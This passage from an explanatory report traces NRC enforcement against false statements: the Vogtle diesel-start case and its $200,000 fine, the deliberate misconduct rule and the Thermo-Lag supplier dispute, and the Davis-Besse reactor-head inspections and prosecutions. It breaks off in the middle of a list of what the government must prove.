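Georgia Power also produced as a witness the secretary who helped prepare the slides. She said that she saw Cash adjust the numbers on a draft, and Robinson acknowledged that OI had not interviewed her. Cash's account had changed. In 1990, when an inspector treated the matter as a question of accuracy, Cash said that he had supplied the figures 18 and 19. In 1993, under subpoena in an inquiry into a possible deliberate falsehood, he said that he did not recall giving Bockhold specific numbers. Robinson accepted that Cash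 might well have adjusted the slide, but did not change his conclusion about Bockhold, because Bockhold had told Cash to exclude the problem starts.

OI relied on the tapes to investigate the event report of 19 April. They show that Mosbaugh's warning reached corporate staff before the report went out. When Hairston joined the conference call, he asked whether there had been any trips. McCoy broke in to say he would "testify to that", and William Shipman, who managed corporate support for the plant, added "Just disavow." Robinson concluded that at least McCoy had chosen wording he thought would leave the trips out, and that McCoy wanted to keep Hairston from learning the details. But Robinson offered two possible meanings for Shipman's remark. The NRC staff later cited this tape as an example of how the recordings had inaudible passages and how people could dispute the content and tone of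 the rest.

Recordings were more useful when they contradicted what someone said later. Before the company sent its June letter, in which it blamed record-keeping, a manager named Horton pointed out that nobody had used his diesel logs to make the count, but he still approved the letter as a member of the plant's review board. He later said that a colleague's argument for the wording had seemed inescapable. The coordinating group found from the transcript that he had kept disagreeing with that colleague until he no longer wanted to argue.

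### OI's findings and the Justice Department's answer

OI finished its report on 17 December 1993. It concluded that Bockhold had acted deliberately on 9 April, both in the presentation and when he approved the letter that Hairston signed. It attributed the false event report to deliberate actions by Hairston, McCoy, Shipman and Bockhold. It found that Hairston and McCoy had shown at least careless disregard in the later letters, Hairston in June and McCoy in August.

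It also accused Bockhold of withholding recent readings that showed too much moisture in the air supply of another diesel. It cleared McDonald of knowingly making a false statement, for lack of evidence, though his statement about Hairston was wrong. Hayes, then OI's director, wrote that many of the taped conversations showed a "closed, deceptive, adversarial attitude" towards the NRC among senior managers.

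OI takes evidence of a possible crime to the Justice Department. It discussed the deliberate violations at Vogtle with the department, which favoured civil remedies over prosecution. This did not establish that the managers were innocent, because prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof and may have other reasons to decline a case.

The report also did not settle what the NRC would do. OI finds facts, including whether someone acted willfully. As Robinson noted, the Office of Enforcement and the agency's lawyers decide whether those facts amount to a violation and what the penalty should be.

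### The enforcement decision

Today, an enforcement panel consists of officials from the region, the technical offices and the Office of Enforcement, with lawyers to advise them. The panel compares OI's report with the inspection findings and proposes a course of action. In July 2026 the NRC added a graded version of this process to its enforcement manual to make the panels more efficient.

Before imposing a serious sanction, the NRC normally offers the company or person a predecisional enforcement conference, where they can dispute the facts, argue that the violation was less serious than it looks, and describe what they have corrected. They can respond in writing instead, and in many cases ask for mediation.

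In the Vogtle case, the coordinating group did much of what a panel would normally do. Its members came from the reactor office, the regional office and the Office of Enforcement, and its chair, David Matthews, had been one of OI's witnesses. The staff wrote their own analysis of OI's report, and Charles Barth, a lawyer for the staff, sent it to Georgia Power and Mosbaugh in May 1994.

The Commission cleared the case on 5 May 1994, and four days later the staff proposed a fine of $200,000. The NRC's *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action* (1994) lists five breaches of the accuracy rule. The covering letter to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* cites the OI investigation and an inspection report as the basis for the case.

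The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff treated the violations together as a severity level II problem, which had a base fine of $80,000. The NRC explained in its press release that it had added 50% because it, rather than the company, had found the errors, and another 100% because the company had missed earlier chances to correct them. The errors had not affected the plant's safe operation, but the NRC considered them serious because several senior managers had shown too little regard for accurate communication.

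The staff's reasons differed from OI's. The staff cited "performance failures" such as poor instructions, unchecked figures and unresolved objections, and did not accuse anyone of lying. They could still fine the company because the accuracy rule does not require intent.

They also sent Georgia Power formal demands for information about six employees. The deliberate misconduct rule did not exist in 1990, and the demands went to the company, though the six also replied for themselves. The staff asked about:

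- Bockhold, who had failed to exercise enough care on all four dates
- McCoy, who had overseen the June and August letters
- Greene, an assistant general manager who approved the June letter without resolving Mosbaugh's objections
- Frederick, an audit supervisor who defended the letter's explanation although his audit had not examined the cause of the error
- Majors, the engineer who drafted the letter and did not fix it when colleagues told him that it failed to correct the April figures
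- Horton, who was responsible for the logs that the letter blamed

Of the six, OI had accused only Bockhold and McCoy in its main findings. The staff made no such demand about Hairston or Shipman. According to the NRC's index of the case, the demand about Bockhold was meant to help the agency decide whether to take further action.

### Georgia Power's defence

Georgia Power replied on 31 July 1994. It admitted that the April letter was inaccurate but blamed Cash. It denied or only partly accepted most of the other violations. It argued that the wrong count was not material, because NRC experts had watched some of the tests and knew about the problem starts. The coordinating group agreed that some of its colleagues knew, but the error was still material because the officials who decided on the restart had relied partly on the company's figures.

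The company also argued that the NRC should judge its event report more leniently because no rule had required the report to include the number of starts. The group rejected this argument because the accuracy rule covers anything a licensee tells the NRC, including information it volunteers.

Georgia Power said that a single, up-to-date log of diesel starts would have prevented the confusion. The group pointed out that the plant had produced such a log by 2 May 1990 and that it listed all three problem starts as "successful", so Cash would have included them even if he had been able to use it.

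The company won on one point, the staff's charge that it had failed to mention past moisture problems in the diesels' air system. On review, the group agreed that this history was not needed to decide on the restart. OI still thought that Bockhold had withheld a recent bad reading, but new evidence indicated that another Vogtle manager had given that reading to an NRC team leader on 9 April, just before the presentation. Robinson conceded that this raised a legitimate question about whether the omission was material.

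Georgia Power also blamed Mosbaugh for not sharing what he knew with colleagues who could have corrected the errors. Robinson replied that Mosbaugh's later hesitation was understandable, because he had raised his concerns on 19 April and had seen what senior managers did with them. The group noted that other managers had their own chances to correct each statement. But it considered Mosbaugh one of three people who should have clarified where the count started before the April event report went out.

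The group criticized Bockhold's reply more harshly than his original mistakes. He denied any failure of his own and thought other people's reviews of the later letters reduced his responsibility for them. The group called this attitude "shockingly deficient". Georgia Power had counselled both men but gave only Cash a reminder under its disciplinary system. The group judged the company's corrective actions "minimally sufficient" and saw no reason to lower the fine.

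In its *Modified Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (February 1995), the NRC dropped the air-quality charge but kept the severity level and the $200,000 penalty. Georgia Power paid it on 1 March.

### The licence-transfer hearing

Georgia Power meanwhile needed the NRC's approval to hand the operation of Vogtle to Southern Nuclear, a sister company, and Mosbaugh also pressed his case by asking for a hearing on the transfer. Only people with a sufficient stake in the outcome can demand a hearing. According to the NRC's *Georgia Power Company, et al* (1993), Mosbaugh qualified because he spent seven days a month at a house 35 miles from the plant. The licensing board turned Hobby away because he had no such stake.

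Mosbaugh argued that Southern Nuclear lacked the character and integrity to hold a licence, partly because its managers had lied about the diesels. To decide whether the company could be trusted to run the plant safely and follow the rules, the board had to consider the pattern of its conduct, including how it had corrected its mistakes, rather than only whether any one letter was false.

The board postponed some preparations until OI had finished. It then heard the diesel issues between April and September 1995. More than 35 witnesses submitted testimony, and the transcript ran to over 12,000 pages. Georgia Power's witnesses could not listen to one another's evidence without the board's permission. The board also ruled that each of them should state when they first suspected that a statement was false, what they did to find out, and what responsibility they bore.

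In December the NRC staff submitted a proposed decision for the board, finding that the evidence did not show deliberate falsehood by Southern Nuclear or by the Georgia Power employees who would move there. Two years earlier OI, an office of the same agency, had concluded the opposite about four Georgia Power managers. The board was free to reject the staff's recommendation. Southern Nuclear now runs Vogtle.

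### Delays and the current caseload

OI took more than three years to investigate Vogtle, and almost five years passed between the first inaccurate letter and the payment of the fine. Such delays keep managers under suspicion, give witnesses time to forget, and let a company leave an error uncorrected while it waits for a decision. At Vogtle, several executives told OI that they could not remember what they had said to one another on 19 April, and without Mosbaugh's tapes the investigators would have had little other evidence of those conversations.

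The NRC now expects OI to finish 90% of its reactor and materials investigations within 12 months. The NRC reports that OI met that deadline in all 62 investigations it closed in fiscal 2025, and that it cut the average length of a case by 18%. But the deadline covers only OI's part of the process. The annual report highlights four investigations that substantiated at least some wrongdoing, and the NRC staff had not yet decided what to do about three of them.

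OI had 100 investigations in its inventory that year, including 44 carried over from the year before. It also handled 37 "assists to staff", which are short inquiries with no specific allegation of wrongdoing. It opened 11 investigations of suspected material false statements, up 57% from seven in fiscal 2024. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* misreports this increase as a 57% decrease. The numbers are small enough to swing widely, and the office had opened 13 such cases in 2022.

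The NRC has not published the share of these investigations that substantiated wrongdoing. It reports that "100 percent" of them produced enough information to determine whether the allegation was substantiated, which means only that OI reached a conclusion in each case. Morgan Lewis, a firm that represents licensees, points out that earlier annual reports gave the number substantiated.

OI also receives little outside scrutiny of how it reaches its conclusions. Its own senior staff carried out its quality review for 2025, which sampled 20 closed cases and found no serious departure from professional standards. At Vogtle, likewise, Robinson assessed the company's objections to an investigation he had led.

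OI sometimes decides that a false record was not a lie. In a 2025 case, trainee reactor operators allegedly signed for watches they had not completed. OI found widespread misunderstanding of the requirements and too little evidence that anyone had deliberately falsified the records.

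## Thermo-Lag: how the rules came to reach individuals and contractors

The NRC had no deliberate misconduct rule during the events at Vogtle. The Commission proposed one on 3 April 1990, two weeks after the power failure there, and adopted a narrower version in August 1991. A few years later Thermal Science, the St. Louis company that made the fire-retardant material Thermo-Lag, disputed the NRC's power to fine a business that holds no licence.

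### The gap before 1991

The NRC issues most of its licences to organisations. When a technician falsified a record, the agency could cite or fine the plant's owner, order the owner to take the technician off licensed work, or issue an order confirming that the owner had already done so. These measures affected the technician only through the employer. Reactor operators were an exception because the NRC can act directly against the personal licences they hold.

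In its 1990 proposal, the Commission warned that wrongdoers could find new work in the industry without the NRC or the new employer learning what they had done. Former employers were often reluctant to pass on bad reports because of state laws and the fear of lawsuits. Evans (2002) attached the proposal's full text to *Background Information*, an email from the NRC's Atlanta office.

Suppliers posed a similar problem. If a supplier sold falsely certified parts to a plant, the plant's owner broke the NRC's requirements by installing them, even though the supplier had deceived the owner.

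The NRC had partly worked around this in two cases in 1988, one involving a medical centre and the other a testing laboratory, by using settlements to impose some of the conditions it now wanted to impose by order. But a settlement needs the other side's consent. The Commission believed that the Atomic Energy Act already let it act against unlicensed people, and that it lacked only the regulations to use that power. It expected to use it in fewer than five cases a year.

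### From "willful" to "deliberate"

The 1990 proposal forbade anyone to willfully cause a licensee to violate an NRC requirement. It also let the NRC issue orders over willful misconduct that broke no requirement, if the misconduct made the agency doubt that licensed work would be done safely. The Commission gave the example of employees using drugs on the job at a company that handled radioactive materials. It had not yet written rules on drug use at such companies.

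Because "willful" includes careless disregard, the proposal covered people who blind themselves to whether a violation has occurred. It excluded simple error, misjudgement, ignorance and confusion, which it left to employers to deal with.

An order could bar a person from licensed work, usually for a fixed period or until he completed training. It could also require him to notify the NRC before he returned, or to tell prospective employers about the order. In deciding whether to issue one, the NRC would consider the person's rank, how closely others supervised him, what he gained, how much danger he caused and whether he admitted the misconduct. Twice a year, the NRC would send every power-reactor licensee a list of the people currently under orders.

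The Commission published the final rule on 15 August 1991 (volume 56 of the Federal Register, page 40664), together with new procedures for issuing orders and fines to unlicensed persons. According to the NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct by Unlicensed Persons* (1998), the final rule applied only to deliberate misconduct and no longer to careless disregard. The Commission also replaced the power to issue orders over misconduct that broke no requirement with an explicit ban on knowingly submitting false information, now paragraph (a)(2). The final rule also covered misconduct that would have caused a violation if nobody had detected it, which the 1990 wording did not mention.

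Commenters had feared that personal liability would make people less candid, and the narrower standard gave conscientious employees less to fear. In the 1990 proposal, the NRC had already promised not to sanction anyone for an honest mistake. But because the proposal also covered careless disregard, employees would have had to trust the NRC to tell recklessness from ordinary negligence, usually after something had gone wrong. By contrast, people generally know at the time whether they are deliberately breaking a requirement.

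The change also gave the promise about honest mistakes more legal force. Evans reminded her colleague that the explanations an agency publishes with a rule are not legally binding. The promise appears in those explanations, but the word "deliberate" is in the rule itself.

The narrower rule may not cover an engineer who suspects that a figure is wrong but deliberately avoids finding out, because it requires actual knowledge. The 1990 definition would have covered him, and a 2014 proposal on "deliberate ignorance" revived the idea of covering such people.

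### The 1998 extension to applicants

The 1991 rule did not yet apply to companies seeking a licence. It also left out companies that sought or held other NRC approvals, such as a certificate for a spent-fuel cask or a standard reactor design, along with their employees and consultants.

The rule left a gap because it depended so heavily on a licensee being involved. A cask maker could obtain its certificate with falsified data without putting any licensee in violation. The NRC thought that such a company could then escape individual enforcement action, even though the false data might hide a serious defect.

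The agency also cited a 1993 case, *Randall C. Orem, D.O.*, in which a consultant to a licence applicant supplied inaccurate information about the status of a facility. The information went into the application, and the Commission found it material to the licensing decision. The 1991 wording would not have covered a consultant who deliberately did the same for an applicant with no existing licence.

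The NRC proposed the extension in October 1996, received only six comments, and put it into effect on 12 February 1998. One utility worried about preliminary figures that companies send before a meeting or telephone call and expect to revise. The NRC replied that a company does not commit deliberate misconduct if it acknowledges that the information is incomplete, provides it in good faith based on the best evidence available, and corrects it later.

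The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, argued that the extension was unnecessary because a general criminal statute, section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, already punishes people who knowingly and willfully make false statements to a federal agency. The NRC pointed out that this statute covers only statements, so it would not cover, for example, an employee who deliberately disables a safety alarm. The agency also expected to use civil penalties more readily than prosecutors would use criminal ones, because civil penalties are less drastic.

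NEI also objected that the NRC could enforce the ban on false information even when no other violation had occurred or would have occurred. The NRC agreed that it could, but answered that a person who deliberately gives false information about something material is a safety concern regardless of the outcome. This follows the reasoning in the North Anna case, where VEPCO was liable for false statements about a fault that turned out to be harmless.

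### The legal authority, and the dispute over fines

The NRC bases the rule on several sections of the Atomic Energy Act, which do different jobs:

- Section 161 contains the power to make regulations. Subsection b covers standards for the possession and use of nuclear material, and subsection i covers regulations to "govern any activity authorized" under the Act, to protect health and safety.
- Section 223 provides criminal penalties for willful violations of regulations and orders made under those two subsections.
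- Section 234 lets the NRC impose civil penalties.

NEI argued mainly that section 161 covers only licensees, because Congress had used the phrase "any person" elsewhere in the Act but left it out of the relevant part of subsection i. The NRC took the omission to mean that Congress had put no limit on whom the agency could regulate, so the power extended to anyone who took part in activities that the Act placed under its control.

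The 1990 proposal also drew on broadcasting law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has a similarly worded general power, and the Supreme Court held in 1968 that the FCC could issue orders to companies with or without a licence. In 1960, however, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had described section 161i as a power over the activities of private licensees, which suggested that it did not reach anyone else. The NRC dismissed the word "licensees" as incidental because that case concerned the government's own bomb tests.

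The NRC's argument for making rules is fairly strong, since a supplier's conduct can plainly affect a plant's safety, but fines are harder to justify. Section 234 authorises them only for violations of certain listed licensing provisions, or of rules issued under them, and for violations for which the NRC could revoke a licence. Section 161 is not among the listed provisions, which mostly forbid people to possess, use or transfer nuclear materials or facilities without a licence. A company that sells fire-retardant material does none of these things.

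The Commission responded by issuing the rule under the listed provisions as well as under section 161. On this view, a supplier who breaks the rule has violated a rule issued under a licensing provision, so section 234 applies. The connection between the rule and the licensing provisions is weak, because a requirement that companies get a licence before they run a reactor is an odd basis for regulating what an unlicensed supplier writes in a letter.

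The agency became less sure of this argument. In 1990 it wrote that once the rule was in place it "will then be able" to fine unlicensed individuals. In the 1998 notice it repeated much of that passage but wrote that it "may be able" to do so. By then Thermal Science had sued the agency over this point.

### How doubts about Thermo-Lag arose

In 1980 the NRC required every nuclear plant to protect from fire at least one set of the equipment needed to shut it down safely. Thermo-Lag was one material used to shield the electrical cables. Its maker, Thermal Science, had more than $58 million in sales to the nuclear industry between 1982 and 1992 (Shaw, 1998, *Thermal Science v. US Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*).

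Thermal Science told the NRC in the early 1980s that it had no control over the tests of its product. The NRC highly valued independent testing because a manufacturer has an interest in the result. Many of the test reports carried the name of Industrial Testing Laboratories ("Industrial"), a small firm in St. Louis.

In 1989 a licensee, Gulf States Utilities, told the NRC that Thermo-Lag might have failed a fire test. Two years later the NRC formed a special team to review the product. At the same time OI and the agency's inspector general opened a joint investigation into possible crimes. In December 1991 inspectors visited Thermal Science and learned that the company had written the Industrial reports itself (Travers, 1999, *Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalties*).

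The NRC then paid two government laboratories, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and Sandia National Laboratories, about $800,000 to test Thermo-Lag, and they found significant failures. In its final report of April 1992, the special team called the material's fire resistance "indeterminate" but rated the problem's safety significance as low. The NRC let plants leave Thermo-Lag in place and continued to approve its installation.

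### The criminal trial

The NRC referred the case to the Justice Department in the autumn of 1992. In September 1994 a federal grand jury in Maryland indicted Thermal Science and its president, Rubin Feldman, on seven counts. One count alleged a conspiracy to impede the NRC, three alleged false statements, and three charged the same statements as willful violations of the deliberate misconduct rule.

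After the defendants moved to dismiss the case, the government agreed to drop the three counts under the NRC's rule. The jury therefore considered only the conspiracy and false-statement counts. On 1 August 1995, after more than two months of trial, it acquitted both defendants on all of them.

### Nine charges and a $900,000 fine

After the acquittal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a civil case. On 1 October 1996 it proposed to fine Thermal Science for nine violations of the deliberate misconduct rule, relying partly on the criminal trial transcript. Each charge covered a letter, a meeting or a package of documents, and several contained more than one false statement.

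| Date | What Thermal Science told the NRC | What the NRC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1991 | Independent laboratories had tested Thermo-Lag many times, and its figures on cable capacity were the most conservative available | It had run the Industrial tests itself, and it had newer and more conservative figures |
| 17 October 1991 | At a meeting, Feldman called Industrial "very independent" and said that it had analysed all the data | Industrial had only watched tests and checked furnace temperatures |
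| 12 November 1991 | It sent two reports on cable capacity in Industrial's name | It had written both, and Industrial had not witnessed one of the tests |
| 3 December 1991 | It sent two fire-test reports on tests under Industrial's "total control" | It had run the tests, written the reports and copied a witness's signature onto some pages |
| 8 May 1992 | Another laboratory, Omega Point, had total control of new tests | Thermal Science controlled the building of the test pieces and the placing of temperature sensors |
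| 16 June 1992 | It repeated the claim and added that the tests met NRC guidance | Omega Point did not have total control, and the tests did not follow the guidance |
| 22 June 1992 | Omega Point's control included quality checks during construction | Omega Point did not fully control those checks |
| 29 July 1992 | Underwriters Laboratories had total control of cable tests in 1986 | It did not |
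| About 31 August 1992 | It sent nine more reports in Industrial's name | It had written all nine, and three of them described witnesses as professional engineers when they were not |

(Cable capacity matters because a fire barrier traps heat, so a wrapped cable can safely carry less current than a bare one.)

Many of the Industrial reports dated from the 1980s, before the rule existed. The NRC could still apply the rule because it based its charges on what the company said and sent in 1991 and 1992, when the agency was asking whether those reports were reliable. The NRC considered the charges more serious because the company had made the statements during an investigation and after its staff had told the company of their concerns.

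The NRC argued that the statements were material because plants relied on Thermo-Lag to meet fire-protection requirements, and because the company was trying to persuade the agency that no further action was needed. A reviewer gives more weight to a test by an outside laboratory than to one by the seller, so a false account of who ran a test can be material even if every temperature in the report is correct.

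Feldman's statements at the October meeting were less clear-cut than the forged signatures the NRC alleged. He told the staff that the company had needed a third party to observe the testing, which was close to what the NRC later said Industrial had done. But he also said that Industrial had reviewed and analysed all the data, and that the arrangement was as independent as possible. His remark about observing might have led a reviewer to ask more questions, but these further claims would have reassured him.

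The NRC graded all nine violations at severity level I. Its enforcement policy set a base fine of $10,000 for a contractor at that level, but the NRC used its discretion to raise the fine to $100,000 per violation, the legal maximum at the time. Its reasons were that the violations were deliberate and repeated, that the company had profited from a poorly tested product, and that the use of Thermo-Lag had reduced fire-safety margins at plants. The last reason is in tension with the NRC's 1992 finding that the safety significance was low. Both can be true, since a plant may lose some of its margin without becoming very dangerous, but the NRC emphasized the harm much more in its 1996 notice.

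The $900,000 total was large for these cases, at more than four times the Vogtle fine, but it was less than 2% of what Thermal Science had earned from selling Thermo-Lag to the nuclear industry.

### The company's suit

In November 1996, just before its deadline to answer the notice, Thermal Science sued in federal court in Missouri to stop the proceedings. It claimed that the fine would put it in double jeopardy, meaning a second prosecution or punishment for the same offence. It also claimed that the NRC had no authority to fine a company that held no licence.

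Two of the nine charges and part of another repeated accusations on which the jury had acquitted the company in the criminal case. Judging by the dates, these were Feldman's statements at the October meeting, the two December reports and one of the November reports. Five of the other charges had not been part of the trial. The company said they were the same in substance as those that had, but the NRC disputed this.

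According to Cordes (1998), in *Litigation Report*, the judge, Charles Shaw, first put the suit on hold while the Supreme Court decided *Hudson v. United States*, a double jeopardy case. In June 1998 he dismissed the suit as premature, because courts normally wait for an agency's final decision and the NRC had only proposed a fine. The company could still answer the notice, ask for a hearing before a licensing board and appeal to the Commission. Even after that, the NRC would have to ask the Attorney General to sue for the money, and the company would be entitled to a completely new trial.

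Shaw recognised an exception for agencies that plainly defy a statute, but he did not think the NRC had clearly done so. He did not decide whether it had the power to impose the fine.

Thermal Science answered the notice two weeks later. It denied all nine violations and said it had never deliberately made a false statement, citing the acquittal. The NRC staff thought this answer too brief to rebut the detailed charges, and on 3 May 1999 they imposed the full $900,000.

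In the order, Travers, the NRC's executive director for operations, relied on *Hudson* to reject the double-jeopardy claim. The Supreme Court held in that case that the government may impose a civil penalty for conduct it has already prosecuted, unless there is the "clearest proof" that the penalty is really criminal. Section 234 allows fines but not imprisonment, Congress labelled the fines civil, and an agency imposes them. The claim was therefore weak. The company's resentment is still understandable, because it had won a criminal trial and now faced many of the same accusations under a lower standard of proof.

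Travers argued that Thermal Science was subject to the rule because section 161 puts no limit on whom the NRC may regulate, courts have read the Act broadly, and the rule names suppliers. His argument on authority did not address the possibility that the company was subject to the rule but not covered by section 234.

### What the Eighth Circuit decided

The company had also appealed against Shaw's dismissal to the federal appeals court that covers Missouri. In the Eighth Circuit's *Thermal Science, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999), issued on 23 July, three judges affirmed the dismissal "somewhat reluctantly". Their only holding was that Shaw had acted within his discretion when he found the suit premature. They left these questions open:

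- whether the fine would put Thermal Science in double jeopardy
- whether section 161 lets the NRC regulate suppliers directly, as well as licensees
- whether section 234 lets the NRC fine a supplier that breaks the deliberate misconduct rule
- whether the NRC has any other administrative remedy against such a supplier if it cannot impose a fine

The judges found neither of the company's arguments compelling, but did not think they could reject either out of hand. The question about section 234 troubled them most. They wrote that the NRC had not adequately discussed it in its briefs, at oral argument or in the Federal Register notices for the 1991 rule. The NRC's lawyer had told them that the Commission "has not determined" whether it could fine non-licensees, even though it had claimed that power when it proposed the rule nine years earlier.

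Cordes (1999), in *Litigation Report*, told the Commission that the agency had not fully argued the question because it wanted the court to wait for a definitive Commission decision. This was consistent with the agency's argument that the suit was premature, but it left the judges without a developed defence of the fine.

The Eighth Circuit judges were also concerned that the events behind the case were more than a decade old and that the NRC, which had referred the company for prosecution, would now judge the same dispute. The company therefore had reason to fear that institutional loyalties might influence the outcome. The judges advised the NRC to settle whether the fine was lawful before it prepared to retry the criminal case "with a reduced burden of proof".

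### The settlement and the unanswered question

The Commission never had to rule on the point in this case because Thermal Science settled for $300,000, a third of the proposed fine, under an agreement dated 8 December 1999 (NRC, *Thermal Science Agrees to $300,000 Settlement with Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1999). The company paid in three equal instalments, and Frank Congel, the NRC's enforcement director, acknowledged the last in January 2002. The settlement was well under half of what the NRC had spent on testing Thermo-Lag at outside laboratories.

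Both sides had reason to settle. Thermal Science avoided an NRC hearing and possibly a second trial over collecting the fine. The NRC avoided the risk of losing on section 234, which could have ended its power to fine unlicensed suppliers and employees across the industry.

The Eighth Circuit's opinion has had little influence on the law of fines. The legal database vLex lists three later cases that cite it, two from 2010 and one from 2016. All three cite it on points of court procedure, such as when a party may appeal early, and none settles whether the NRC can fine a supplier. An unlicensed company or employee that the NRC fines can therefore still raise Thermal Science's objection. The argument about section 234 does not affect the NRC's power to refer a case for prosecution, and it has much less force against an order that bars someone from licensed work, which the NRC issues under its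 general powers in section 161.

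## Davis-Besse: statements under oath, a corroded reactor and criminal trials

Prosecutors failed to convict Thermal Science of lying to the NRC, but a little over a decade later they convicted two men from Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio. In the autumn of 2001, the plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FirstEnergy), wanted to postpone a safety inspection. Its staff told the NRC that earlier inspections had covered much more of the reactor than they had.

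### The bulletin on cracked nozzles

The fuel in a reactor of this type sits in a steel vessel under a domed lid, called the head. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles passed through the head and carried the control rods, which operators lower to slow the nuclear reaction. The cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes the carbon steel that made up most of the head. Water that leaked out boiled away and left a crust of boric acid. A crack that ran around a nozzle was more dangerous than one that ran along it, because the pressure could blow the nozzle out and let the coolant escape.

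Engineers could examine the nozzles only during refuelling, every two years, by pushing a camera through 18 small openings around the base of the head. Judge Gibbons (2010), in *United States v. Siemaszko*, described the three inspections that mattered later. The first, in 1996, lasted an hour because of radiation limits. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who directed it, estimated that he had seen 50 or 60% of the head. He suggested adding access doors, but FirstEnergy never added them. The second, in 1998, found lumps of boric acid.

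By 2000 the deposits kept the camera out of five of the openings. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge that year, had workers spray the head with hot water and knock off chunks with metal bars, but large deposits remained at the top. He put a hold on the head that required action before the plant restarted. His supervisor, David Geisen, lifted the hold on the grounds that staff would clean off all the deposits first, but they did not.

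The NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01 on 3 August 2001, after cracks were found running around nozzles at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. It gave plant operators thirty days to describe their inspections from the past four years and anything that had obstructed them. Operators of high-risk plants such as Davis-Besse also had to justify continuing to operate if they did not plan to inspect the nozzles by 31 December.

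FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled in the spring of 2002. In the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), the company acknowledged that its staff had estimated a January shutdown would last 45 days instead of 34 and cost more, mainly because the company would have to buy replacement power.

### What FirstEnergy told the NRC

FirstEnergy sent its first answer on 4 September. Siemaszko's early draft said that staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles in 2000. He changed this to a "majority" when Goyal questioned it, then to 90% when Rodney Cook, the contractor who coordinated the answers, asked what "majority" meant. Cook deleted the figure after Goyal objected again. The final letter still claimed that the narrow gap above the head "does not impede visual inspection". Goyal testified that he refused to approve the letter until Siemaszko assured him that he could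 see the whole head.

The NRC was not satisfied, and on 28 September it urged the company to consider shutting down before the end of the year. Geisen then took a larger part. The appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Geisen*, which the NRC (2010) attached to a motion in its own case against him, describes his role. On 3 October he told NRC staff by telephone that the company had inspected the whole head, and that deposits had obscured only five or six nozzles. He made a similar claim in a slide for a meeting on 11 October, based on videos from 1998 and 2000. Right after the meeting he realised that the videos did not cover every nozzle, but he decided to correct the error later.

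The company now needed the 1996 inspection to fill the gap. On 17 October it sent the NRC a table of the nozzles, drafted by Siemaszko, with a footnote that in 1996 "the entire RPV [reactor pressure vessel] head was inspected". FirstEnergy's analysts assumed from this that no nozzle was leaking in May 1996. They calculated that a crack that started then would take seven and a half years to become unsafe, well after the spring of 2002. If nobody had seen most of the head in 1996, the analysts had no valid basis for starting the calculation in May of that year.

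For the trials, an expert named Melvin Holmberg went through the videos and counted the nozzles.

| Inspection | Nozzles FirstEnergy reported viewing | Nozzles visible on the video | Nozzles visible clearly enough to meet the bulletin's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 of 69 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 of 69 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 of 69 | 23 | 5 |

The company had written only that it "viewed" the nozzles, so its figures should be compared with the number visible on the video. Its figure for 1998 was modestly overstated, but its figure for 2000 was almost double the number visible. The error for 1996 mattered most because the risk calculation depended on it.

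FirstEnergy also had to explain why its table gave no results for individual nozzles for 1996. It wrote that the video had no narration to show where the camera was. In fact, the technicians had called out the numbers of the bolts around the head as they moved the camera, and Holmberg used those numbers to identify the nozzles. Prosecutors produced a map Siemaszko had used that showed the same bolt numbers.

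On 30 October the company sent photographs from the videos. Geisen's captions called the photographs "representative", but they left out the larger piles of boric acid. On 8 November Geisen showed NRC staff parts of the videos. Allen Hiser, one of the staff, recalled that Geisen skipped forward repeatedly and declined to play the 2000 tape because it was "even worse". Geisen testified that he had played the whole 1996 tape. Hiser also recalled Siemaszko saying, at a meeting the following week, that he would swear on a stack of bibles to the quality of the work in 2000.

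The NRC still wanted an earlier shutdown. On 28 November FirstEnergy offered to shut down the reactor on 16 February 2002, several weeks earlier than planned, and to inspect every nozzle. The NRC accepted on 4 December.

### The cavity

In March 2002, during that shutdown, workers found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor head, by chance, when one of the cracked nozzles moved. Boric acid from a cracked nozzle had eaten through the carbon steel and left only the stainless-steel lining, a quarter to three-eighths of an inch thick. The plant stayed shut for two years.

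NRC inspectors investigating the cause noticed irregularities in FirstEnergy's answers to the bulletin and referred them to the Office of Investigations, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). The NRC had depended on an insider and his tapes at Vogtle, but the best evidence at Davis-Besse was the company's own videos. Hiser, who had seen excerpts in 2001, watched these videos during the investigation and saw far more boric acid than he had expected. If the NRC had watched them in full before making its decision, it would probably have recognised the problem months earlier.

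Prosecutors charged the men with misrepresenting the inspections and the deposits, which might have led someone to look for the cavity. None of the false statements charged in the indictment was about the cavity itself, which nobody had yet found in 2001.

### What the oath adds

The bulletin was a formal demand under 10 CFR 50.54(f), so FirstEnergy had to answer in writing under oath or affirmation. Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act also requires an oath or affirmation for reactor licence applications and for statements made in connection with those licences. The NRC's rule on applications, 10 CFR 50.30, repeats the requirement and extends it to amendments.

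A person who signs under oath can be charged with perjury if he swears to something material that he does not believe. The company must also choose someone to vouch for the answer, which may prompt that person to ask questions first. But the officer who swears to a long technical letter has seldom done the work it describes, so he has to rely on what his staff know.

FirstEnergy dealt with this through cover documents called "green sheets", which employees signed to show that they had contributed to a letter or reviewed it. The sheets helped prosecutors connect particular people with particular letters, but a signature did not always mean that the signer had checked the letter carefully. Geisen signed the first letter's sheet both for himself and for his supervisor. He testified that his job was to see that the parts about the plant's design "sounded right" and that the appropriate members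 of his staff had signed.

The oath played little part in the prosecutions. The government brought every charge under a statute that does not require an oath, and it relied partly on unsworn statements made in telephone calls, slides and meetings.

### The two criminal statutes

That statute was section 1001 of title 18, the general law on false statements to federal agencies. The government must prove five things beyond a reasonable doubt:

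1. The defendant made a statement.
2. It was false or fraudulent.
3. It was material.
4. The defendant made it knowingly and willfully.
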